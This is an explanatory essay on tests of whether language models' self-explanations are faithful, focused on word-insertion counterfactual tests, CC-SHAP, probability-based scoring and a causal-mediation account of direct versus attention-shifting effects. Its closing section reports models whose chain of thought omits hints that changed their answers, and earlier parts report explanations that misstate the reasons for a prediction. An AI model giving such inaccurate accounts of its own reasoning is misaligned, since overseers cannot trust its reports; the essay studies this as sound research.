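# Do inserted words change a model's prediction directly, or by shifting its attention?

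## How an edit to the input is used to test an explanation

Most language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. Researchers often test whether an explanation matches what happened inside the model by adding a word to the input and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. If the answer changes and the explanation leaves the word out, they judge the explanation unfaithful to the model.

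That judgement assumes the model used the added word. But the word may instead have changed how much the model relied on the words already there, and one of those may have determined the answer. The more often this happens, the less we can trust the experiment.

### Explanations and faithfulness

A natural language explanation is a free-text reason that a model gives for its prediction. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, contrasts it with a highlight, which only marks parts of the input. One of its examples comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The premise is that a white race dog is running on a track, the hypothesis is that the dog is running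 around his yard, and the right label is contradiction. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which a highlight could not provide because neither sentence contains that background knowledge.

This freedom makes such explanations readable but hard to check. The words of the explanation need not correspond to particular words of the input, so tests designed for highlights cannot be applied to them directly.

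An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who give this definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A complete copy of the model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody, while asking readers how they would have decided and repeating their reasons back to them would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant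 will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes that the model used that reason. Explanations that models write about themselves can lead to this mistake because they are easy to obtain and often look convincing, as *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) points out.

Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no shared formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers tend to define it by whatever test they run. Many of these tests check a necessary condition, such as that an explanation should respond to changes in the input that alter the prediction. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but one that passes may still be unfaithful in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness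 rather than give a yes-or-no verdict.

A model's real reasons for a prediction are usually unknown, as Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, so an explanation can rarely be checked against them directly. Human judges cannot supply these reasons, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The correct answers to the task do not help either, because a model can be wrong for a definite reason, and a faithful explanation would give that reason.

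*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools that turn a model's internal activity into verbal descriptions help predict the effect of editing a prompt. An AI agent was given a transcript of a model's behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's forecasts better than the transcript alone did. The tools' outputs usually described both what the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the first caused the second appeared for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour. The comparison did not include methods that alter the internal activity instead of reading it. The results help explain why so much of the evidence about models' reasons still comes from changing the input.

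### Changing one thing and watching the output

An input edit is a change to a model's input text, such as inserting or deleting words, that a researcher makes to see how the output changes. The idea, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Compared to What?*, is to alter one factor, hold everything else constant, and attribute any difference in the output to that factor. Researchers have used the method to look for demographic bias and to test whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes out before answering.

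Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which the edit works well. A user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The function actually multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, the researchers sampled 30 responses, and 26 misstated the range. They then renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, leaving the arithmetic unchanged. Only 1 of 30 responses then contained the error, so the original names had caused it.

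An edit causes a flip when it changes the model's top prediction. Yang and colleagues define the flip rate as the fraction of inputs for which this happens, and they note that the measure is coarse. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model has responded to it, but the answer is still "yes", so the change doesn't count as a flip. A much smaller shift does count if it changes the model's answer.

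The counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues inserts words that change a model's prediction, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses similar edits to train models to explain themselves better. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to choose whether Jordan did it to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model picks "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers add one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. Cheah and colleagues attribute the switch to the added word because it is the only controlled difference between the two prompts. A faithful explanation of the new answer should therefore mention the secrecy, and one that only describes Jordan as a generous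 colleague doesn't reflect what drove the answer.

If nothing else changed and the model does not answer at random, we can conclude that adding "secretly" made the difference. Cheah and colleagues remove the randomness by having the model always produce its most probable output. The experiment does not show how the word made the difference, and they acknowledge that they are using the observable influence of an edit as a proxy for internal computation they cannot see. To understand what this proxy might miss, we need to know how a model combines the words in its input.

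### How a model combines words

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the MIT lecture notes *Transformers* (2024), "talked" may become "talk" and "ed". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position.

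*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," where "it" refers to the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road. A separate vector for each word can't represent this difference, so the network has to bring information from some words to others, which it does through attention.

For attention, the network computes three more vectors for each token by multiplying the token's current vector by each of three matrices learned in training. The query represents the token when it gathers information from other tokens. The key represents it when other tokens may draw on it, and the value is the content they receive if they do. The calculation for the token at position i has three steps.

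1. Score every available token j by multiplying the query of i with the key of j, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, d, keeps the scores from growing too large: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d.
2. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1.
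3. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight: outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose "it" could attend only to "chicken", "road" and "because", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change elsewhere raises the score of "road" to 2, the weights become roughly 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The weight on "chicken" falls by about 30%, even though its score hasn't changed, because the weights must sum to 1. An edit can change how much each token contributes, which queries and keys determine, or what it contributes, which values determine.

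A real model repeats this computation across many heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Several heads run in parallel, so one can track grammar while another tracks what a pronoun refers to. The original transformer had 8 heads in each layer. A layer consists of its heads and a small network that processes each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The most probable token is the top prediction.

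Stacking layers makes attention weights harder to interpret. By the second layer, the vector at "it" contains some information from "chicken", so a later token that attends to "it" also receives some of that information.

Models also differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In GPT-style models, which write text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those into weights of zero. In the chicken sentence, the vector at "it" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to "tired" or to "wide", and the model has to work out what "it" refers to at a later position. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) attends in both directions, so "tired" can change the vector at "it". T5, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*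 (2019), has an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output from left to right. Atanasova and colleagues ran their test on a T5 model, whereas Cheah and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models, which attend only to the current and earlier tokens. Inserting a word into the input of a left-to-right model leaves the vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged, but in an encoder that reads both ways it can change the vector of every token in the input.

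### Two ways for one word to change an answer

In the example where Jordan secretly stayed late, the value vectors of "secretly" may have carried the idea of concealment forward and led the model to predict "to take credit". This route is content use, in which the added word's own content feeds into the prediction.

Alternatively, "secretly" may have redirected the model's attention. It would then have contributed little content of its own but changed the queries and keys in later layers, so that "stayed late at the office" received more attention and "a colleague's report" received less. The answer would then depend on a phrase that was already in the prompt. Both routes produce the same flip, so someone who sees only the prompts and answers can't tell them apart. The routes can also mix, since content that "secretly" passes to a neighbouring token in one layer may change that token's key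 in the next.

Suppose the model's explanation for its new answer is that people who stay late at the office often want others to notice their work. The counterfactual test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it leaves out "secretly". That verdict is fair if the model based its answer on the content of "secretly". But if the word instead redirected the model's attention, the explanation may have included the phrase that decided the answer.

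Whether the verdict would then be a mistake depends on what an explanation is meant to do. Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that further edits can check, and expressly not as an account of the model's internal computation. By that standard, the explanation should include "secretly" whether the word changed the answer directly or by shifting the model's attention, because the answer would have been different without it. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the reasoning process, so the route matters. Under their definition, an explanation that names the late hours and omits "secretly" would be incomplete, because it leaves out the word that drew the model's attention to them, but it would not be a fabrication.

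## The counterfactual test and the doubt its authors raised

In the paper that introduced the counterfactual test, Atanasova and colleagues wrote that an inserted word might shift a model's attention to other parts of the input. They guessed that this is rare and left the question for future work. Whether their guess is reasonable depends partly on what kinds of words they inserted and what they counted as a failure.

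### How the test works

Atanasova and colleagues trained models based on T5-base, one of the smaller versions of T5, to give both a prediction and an explanation. The training data came from three datasets in which people had written reasons for the correct answers. In e-SNLI the model does natural language inference, in CoS-E it answers a common-sense question with three options, and in ComVE it picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

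For each input, the test has four steps.

1. The model predicts an answer for the original text.
2. A program picks four random positions in the text and proposes four insertions for each, trying them one at a time.
3. The model answers every edited text, and the researchers keep the insertions that flip its prediction.
4. The model explains its new answer. If the explanation mentions none of the inserted words, the researchers judge it unfaithful.

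Let f(x) be the model's prediction for the original input x, W the set of inserted words, x′ the edited input, and e′ the model's explanation for its new prediction. The explanation fails the test if the prediction changes (f(x′) ≠ f(x)) but e′ includes none of the inserted words (W ∩ e′ = ∅).

Some of the insertions came from a trained editor, a T5-base model. To train it, the researchers hid one to three consecutive tokens of an input, showed the editor the label the model being tested had predicted, and had it restore the missing text. This taught the editor what sort of words go with each label. During the test, they gave it a label the model had not predicted, so that it would propose words suited to that label.

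As a baseline, the researchers also inserted random words from WordNet, a large lexical database, putting an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. They did not choose these words to support any answer, and some of the resulting sentences were odd, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes".

An explanation should pass if it refers to the inserted words in any form, including a synonym, but the researchers' program looked only for the words themselves. To check whether this failed explanations unfairly, one author read the results for the first 100 test inputs of each model, 800 in total, and found no paraphrases. Missed synonyms are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results that follow.

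### What the test found

The researchers tried four set-ups, which differed in whether one model or two produced the prediction and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was conditioned on a particular label. None was consistently more faithful than the others. The ranges below cover all four.

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs where a random word caused a flip | 35–39% | 39–52% | 34–42% |
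| Inputs where the editor caused a flip | 50–60% | 50–54% | 47–51% |
| Flips left unmentioned, random words | 54–60% | 76–84% | 74–83% |
| Flips left unmentioned, editor | 41–53% | 75–86% | 67–80% |
| Unfaithful explanations as a share of all inputs, both sources combined | 31–37% | 49–59% | 43–52% |

The highest totals were 37.04% on e-SNLI, 51.90% on ComVE and 59.04% on CoS-E. These 2023 results are for a small model trained to imitate human explanations, and they are weak evidence about current systems. The totals also depend on how many insertions the researchers tried. An input counts if the search finds any insertion that changes the model's answer but isn't mentioned in its explanation, so trying more insertions can only raise the total. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the totals as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

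In 10 of the 12 pairings of set-up and dataset, the explanations left out randomly inserted words more often than words the editor inserted. The authors conjecture that this is because random words are rare in the datasets. If "ardently" seldom or never appeared in the training explanations, a model may be unlikely to write it in a new one, even if the word influenced its answer.

A shift in the model's focus would produce the same pattern. The editor tends to insert words that give some reason for the new answer, and an explanation can repeat that reason. A random adverb usually gives no reason, so if it flips the answer, it may do so by disturbing how the model weighs the other words. The explanation is then less likely to mention it. The published figures can't separate these two accounts. Separating them would require at least a comparison between rare and common words that are equally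 irrelevant to the answer.

Both exceptions come from a set-up in which one model writes an explanation and another model reads it, along with the input, before predicting. In this set-up and one other of the four in the original experiments, an inserted word could flip the answer by changing the explanation, as well as through its own content or a shift of focus.

### The caveat

Atanasova and colleagues write that confounding factors, besides the edits, could cause the change in prediction. For example, the model might "change its focus" to other parts of the text and no longer base its decision on the inserted words. The term "confounding" is a little misleading because it suggests a rival cause. In their example, the inserted words still cause the change, but indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to words that were already there.

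In response, they presume that an explanation should point to the edit even in these cases, because inserting it changed the model's prediction. They note that this agrees with the literature on counterfactual explanations, which treats such edits as explanations in their own right.

They also hypothesize that confounding factors are rare, especially with insertions as opposed to deletions. They offer no measurements to support this and don't explain why insertions should be less prone to confounding.

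If we accept their view of what explanations are for, the guess hardly matters. It matters if a faithful explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning process, because an explanation that omits the inserted word may then be incomplete without being made up. The authors nearly grant this in their limitations section, saying that an explanation which misses the reasons for the flip may still be faithful to other factors behind the prediction. Someone who wants to know whether the model made up its reasons therefore needs the guess to be right.

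How accurate the test needs to be depends on its use. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases behind the 37.04% total for e-SNLI, the insertion had redirected the model's attention and the explanation correctly named the words it turned to. Removing these cases would lower the total to about 33%, which is not an important change. If it were half of the cases, the total would fall to about 19%. The test would still have found many bad explanations, but the chance that the explanation in any particular failure had left out the model's reason would be no better than even.

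Some of the published failures still look like failures however the inserted word affected the model. When the researchers changed "Nobody hates paying taxes" to "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", the model reversed its choice of which sentence violated common sense. Its explanation was "Paying taxes is a good thing" both times, which does not explain why the answer changed.

Other cases are harder to judge. In one e-SNLI input, the premise has two women having drinks at a bar, and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar." The model correctly predicted contradiction and explained that two women are not three women. When the editor inserted "together" into the hypothesis, the model switched to entailment and explained, "Two women are three women."

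The word "together" doesn't change how many women there are. Perhaps its meaning made the hypothesis seem more like the scene in the premise. Or perhaps it drew the model's attention away from "two" and "three", in which case the explanation was right to cite the numbers, though its claim about them was absurd. The test result is the same in both cases.

### The blue suit

The first example in the paper shows the difficulty most clearly. The premise describes a man in a black suit, a white shirt and a black bow tie playing an instrument with his symphony around him. The hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted neutral and explained, "Not all men are tall." This is sensible, since the premise doesn't mention the man's height.

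The editor then inserted "blue", which turned the hypothesis into "A tall person in a blue suit." The model switched its prediction to contradiction, which is also sensible because the suit in the premise is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which failed the test because it doesn't include "blue".

The doubt does nothing to rescue this explanation. If "blue" had redirected the model, the obvious place for it to turn was "black", and the explanation doesn't mention that either. It gives a bad reason about height for an answer that almost certainly should have depended on colour. (It's possible that the model would have reacted to any added adjective, in which case colour played no part. One would need a control edit, meaning an edit that should not matter, to rule this out.)

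The model might instead have explained, "The suit in the premise is black." The word "black" was irrelevant while the hypothesis mentioned no colour, but became decisive once "blue" was inserted. So "blue" may have affected the prediction partly by making "black" relevant. T5's encoder reads in both directions, so a word in the hypothesis can change how the model processes the premise. The model may also have retained the content of "blue" and compared the two colours. A contradiction is a relation between two statements, so it is hard to see how the model could properly identify one without using something from both.

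This imaginary explanation would fail the test because it doesn't contain the word "blue", even though it gives half of the real reason and most readers could infer the other half. "The suit is not blue" would pass, although it conveys much the same idea. The result therefore depends on which side of the comparison the explanation includes. Natural language inference involves many such comparisons, so it is risky to assume that a changed prediction on e-SNLI depends on the inserted word alone.

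Atanasova and colleagues also proposed a test that builds a new input from the reasons given in an explanation, without inserting words into the original, and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. An explanation that named only the decisive words already in the original input could pass this test if those words were enough to produce the answer. On ComVE, the researchers counted between 22.7% and 40.3% of explanations as unfaithful, depending on the set-up. On e-SNLI the figure was below 10% of all inputs, but they could build a new input for fewer than half of them. They had no way to build one for CoS-E. The test also replaces much of the original text, so it has the drawback of changing several things at once.

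### Consistency between answers and explanations

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) make a broader criticism in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They repeat the caveat about a shift of focus as one limitation of the counterfactual test. Their main argument is that this test and others like it cannot measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs without examining the process that produced them. They argue that these tests instead measure self-consistency, or whether the model's outputs agree with one another.

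They argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. A model might compute its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still be consistent. They compare the tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may go a long time without contradicting themselves. A test of faithfulness would be more like a lie detector, which relies on signals that the suspect can't easily control.

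This criticism is correct about what the counterfactual test observes, but it may prove less than it appears to. If inserting a word flips the prediction, the word affected the model's process, though the flip doesn't show how. The doubt about shifted focus is therefore a specific case of Parcalabescu and Frank's complaint, and it is easier to test because it concerns a particular internal event that someone could look for.

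Their own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require specially written insertions. It estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. The estimates are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that token is added to different subsets of the other tokens. If φⱼ is the value for token j, its share of the total is rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|, which is negative if adding the token lowers the output on average. For the explanation, the researchers average these shares over all the tokens the model wrote. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's averaged shares, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

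Suppose that "black", "blue" and "tall" had shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the answer about the suit, and 0.7, 0 and 0.3 in the explanation. The cosine similarity would be about 0.63. The explanation would get substantial credit for depending on "black" and lose some for not depending on "blue". This treats a half-right explanation more fairly than a yes-or-no word match does. The explanation can also get credit for a word it doesn't contain, as long as the word influenced what the model wrote.

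Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP's lack of input edits as an advantage. The method needs no handwritten edits, but it calculates Shapley values by masking parts of the text and observing how the output changes. Each change raises the same question as the insertion of "blue". When unmasking a token changes the output, the token may have contributed its own content or altered the influence of the other tokens, and its Shapley value includes both effects.

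They ran CC-SHAP and earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For explanations written after the answer, average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. The share of examples that passed the counterfactual test ranged from 7% to 95%. In their version, a model also passes if no insertion changes its answer, so these figures aren't comparable with those for T5. CC-SHAP agreed with the counterfactual test more often than with any other test, but most of the correlations were weak.

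They also applied CC-SHAP to one of the original insertions. In the CoS-E question "Where can books be read?", adding "outside" after "Where" had switched the T5 model's answer from a table to a backpack. Parcalabescu and Frank computed contributions for five other models, with and without the word. The contributions to the answer were similar in all five. The contributions to the explanation changed in every model except GPT-2, where they barely differed.

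This is close to the measurement needed to test the doubt. If "outside" had shifted a model's attention, we would expect the existing words' contributions to the answer to change, and they mostly did not. But this is a single question, and the result is relevant only for models whose answer flipped when the word was added, because a model unaffected by the insertion would
 go on using the other words as before.

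### How far the answer moves

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, kept the insertions but changed the scoring. They point out that a model could pass the original test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation, because the explanation would always contain the inserted word. They also object to counting only flips in the model's answer, since a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count while a rise from 1% to 49% does not.

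They measure the effect with the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum is over the possible answers, and the result is between 0 (no change) and 1 (a complete change). With two possible answers, the move from 49% to 51% gives a distance of 0.02, and the move from 1% to 49% gives 0.48.

The researchers then calculate the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, across many insertions. They call this the Correlational Counterfactual Test. A high score means that explanations tend to mention the words that mattered and leave out those that didn't. A model can no longer score well by copying out the entire input, because it would then mention influential and irrelevant words alike.

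Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions with longer human explanations than CoS-E. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and used a language model to discard the four-fifths of insertions that sounded least natural. When the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 0.411 on e-SNLI, 0.172 on ComVE and 0.083 on ECQA. The smallest, with 7 billion, scored 0.245, 0.040 and 0.047.

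The ECQA results show why the new scoring was useful. By the original measure, the largest model's explanations were best on ECQA, where they failed to mention the inserted word in only 24.1% of the cases where it changed the answer, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI and 70.0% on ComVE. But under the new scoring, the model's correlation on ECQA was close to zero. Its explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not the words had affected the answer.

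None of this resolves the doubt about focus, because the total variation distance depends only on P and Q, the probabilities before and after the insertion. Suppose that in the example of Jordan, who "secretly" stayed late to finish a colleague's report, the inserted word raises the probability of "to take credit" from 0.2 to 0.7. The distance is 0.5 whether the idea of secrecy changed the prediction directly or the word shifted the model's attention to the late hours. An explanation that mentions only the late hours lowers the correlation by the same amount in both cases.

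The correlation shows that explanations carry some information about which insertions had an effect. On e-SNLI, the largest model's explanations carried a fair amount, which is evidence that they are related to the prediction. But the correlation doesn't measure what share of the effects came from the inserted words' own content. A low score is also ambiguous, since it could come from hidden reasons, redirected attention or, as on ECQA, wordy explanations.

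### Later uses of the test

Researchers have since applied the test to more models, used it to judge methods for improving explanations, and turned it into a training signal. None of four such papers from 2025 and 2026 investigates whether the insertions work by shifting the model's focus.

The largest study, *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), covers 62 models from eight families. It correlates whether an explanation mentions the inserted word with whether the prediction flips, instead of with the total variation distance, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. This simpler score accounted for 92% of the variance in the earlier one. Larger models did better within each family. Models trained to follow instructions had no clear advantage over models that imitated human explanations, and many of the apparent differences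 were due to the length of the explanations.

The authors list several limitations of inserting words, but they don't include a shift of focus. They do discuss inputs that already contain a sufficient reason for the answer, where the insertion adds another one. The model may then use the new word without changing its prediction much. This is roughly the reverse of our problem, in which the prediction changes although the model may have made little use of the word's content.

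They also suggest designing tasks with several plausible ways to reach an answer, using insertions that affect only some of them, and checking whether models report the one they used. This would partly settle the doubt if the researchers could independently establish which one the model had used.

Atanasova returned to the test two years later. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had four models revise their own explanations and measured success only by the counterfactual test. The best version used attention weights to pick the five most important words in the input and gave these to the model as feedback. After three rounds of revision, the average share of flips where the explanation didn't mention the inserted word had fallen from 54.81% to 36.02%.

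This is weak evidence that the inserted words themselves had received a lot of attention, which would count against the idea that they mainly redirected it to other words. Five words is a large part of a short input, so the inserted word would often make the list by chance. Revised explanations were also longer and had more room to mention it. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that attention weights may not consistently reflect a word's actual importance.

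Of the four, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) is the most careful about what the method can establish. Its authors describe their scores as behavioural probes, not as proof that an explanation reveals the model's internal reasoning. The paper adapts the test to images by removing an object, such as a backpack, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. As a control for damage from the image editor, the same software also redraws the picture without removing anything. This control can't show whether removing a backpack made the model attend more to something else. Atanasova and colleagues expected such effects to be more common with removals.

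The doubt matters more in practice when the test is used to train models. Cheah and colleagues reward a model when its explanation mentions an inserted word that flipped the answer, or omits one that didn't. On random insertions, training raised the correlation between flips and mentions from near zero to 0.536 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.404 for a Qwen model of the same size. The researchers caution that they recorded the flips before training, so part of the gain may come from changes in the models' answers rather than better explanations.

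This reward does not depend on how the word caused the flip. In the suit example, "The suit is not blue" would earn the reward but "The suit in the premise is black" would not, even if "blue" had affected the answer mainly by drawing the model's attention to "black".

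## Direct and indirect effects of inserted text

Atanasova and colleagues called a shift in the model's focus a confounding factor. In causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, confounding is a different problem and is corrected in a different way. Describing their doubt correctly makes it easier to test.

### Confounding or mediation?

A confounder is, roughly, a common cause of a treatment and an outcome. Suppose a researcher collected stories about people who stay late at the office, and found that a model answered "to take credit" more often when a story contained the word "secretly". The word might not have affected the answer. Stories about scheming colleagues tend to contain both "secretly" and other signs of selfish motives, so the plot could explain both the word and the answer.

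Inserting "secretly" into a finished story rules out confounding, because the rest of the story stays the same. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) give the formal condition in *On the definition of a confounder*. Let A be the treatment that a case receives, and Yₐ the outcome it would have under treatment a. There is no confounding if Yₐ is independent of A, so that knowing which treatment a case received doesn't help predict how it would respond to either one. Drug trials achieve this by assigning treatments at random. Researchers who study a language model can do better by running the same input with and without the word and observing both outcomes.

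The counterfactual test keeps only the insertions that flip the model's prediction, so the remaining cases are unrepresentative of insertions in general. In each of them, though, the insertion did cause the flip.

VanderWeele and Shpitser compare six definitions of a confounder, and all six cover only variables that precede the treatment. They add that one could widen this to any variable the treatment doesn't affect. A shift of focus that results from the insertion meets neither condition. (Atanasova and colleagues are hardly alone in using the term loosely. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) notes its "diverse and vague meanings" in different literatures.)

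Whether inserted words change a prediction directly or by shifting the model's attention is a question about mediation, in which a cause works through an intermediate step. A separate problem is that an insertion changes several things at once, such as the sentence's length and naturalness, and one of these may flip the answer instead of the word's meaning. Choosing the inserted words at random would remove confounding but wouldn't resolve either problem.

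### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A doctor who wants to know how much the drug helps in practice needs its total effect, including the effect of the aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to eliminate the headaches needs the drug's direct effect, which is the effect it would have if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

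For an edit, let x be the original input and x′ the edited one. Let Z be the intermediate step, so that Z(x) is its state when the model reads x, and let Y be the probability of the new answer. Then Y(x′, Z(x)) is the probability of that answer when the model reads the edited input but the intermediate step stays as it was for the original. With E for the average over many inputs, Pearl's definitions are:

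- Total effect: E[Y(x′, Z(x′))] − E[Y(x, Z(x))]
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(x′, Z(x))] − E[Y(x, Z(x))]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(x, Z(x′))] − E[Y(x, Z(x))]

These effects are "natural" because the intermediate step takes whatever state it would have had anyway in each case. A researcher could instead fix it at one level for everybody, which gives a controlled direct effect that can differ from the natural one. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero because the patient would have taken no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher prescribes aspirin.

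Natural effects are hard to measure in people because researchers would have to observe the same patients both treated and untreated. But a language model can process the same text any number of times, so researchers can run it on x, record the intermediate step, and then run it on x′ with that step set to its recorded value. The practical difficulty is finding a way to set the step.

We can apply this to the man in the suit. The premise gave him a black suit, and inserting "blue" into the hypothesis switched the model's answer from neutral to contradiction. Let the intermediate step be how strongly the model draws on each of the words that were already there, above all "black". The direct route is then content use, and the indirect route is redirected attention. With invented numbers, the probability of "contradiction" might be:

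| | Focus as in the original | Focus as in the edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Without the content of "blue" | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| With the content of "blue" | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.50, so the remaining 0.20 comes from the two routes acting together.

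Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, explain this kind of remainder as the part of an effect that requires both the cause and the intermediate step it produced. Here it equals 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.10. One of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group turns female. The group of males produces the female, but she must then mate with a male to have offspring. von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, repeat a more extreme case, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works.

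A remainder of this kind seems likely whenever an answer depends on comparing two words, such as "blue" and "black". If nearly all the remaining probability in the example goes to "neutral", the answer flips only when both routes act together, so the flip can't be attributed to just one of them.

The size of each share also depends on where we start. If we start with the edited text and remove only the content of "blue", the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The direct route then seems to account for 0.40 of the total of 0.70, or 57%, compared with 29% when we started from the original. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of reversing it (here, 0.30 − (−0.40) = 0.70). In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total, because the strength of each influence doesn't depend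 on the others, but the softmax alone makes a transformer nonlinear. A claim that some percentage of an insertion's effect is direct is therefore incomplete without the starting point.

A claim of a direct effect must name the intermediate step that the effect bypasses, because the effect may still work through other steps. Von Kügelgen and colleagues estimated a country's direct effect on the death rate among confirmed COVID-19 cases by separating out the part that worked through patients' ages. That direct effect still included the effects of hospitals, air pollution and public policy.

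### Hints that point to an answer

Attention is internal to the network, but some models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read and replace this intermediate step. A common version of the counterfactual test inserts a hint into the question instead of an adjective, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the researchers judge the reasoning unfaithful.

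Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models were swayed by cues their reasoning never mentioned, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *CRoS* (October 2026) uses the test to measure whether a new training method makes reasoning more faithful.

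The results depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model might write that a professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge that requires the model to give the hint as a reason for its answer doesn't. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, found that overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between scoring methods. For hints that encourage the model to agree with someone, the gap was 43.4 points.

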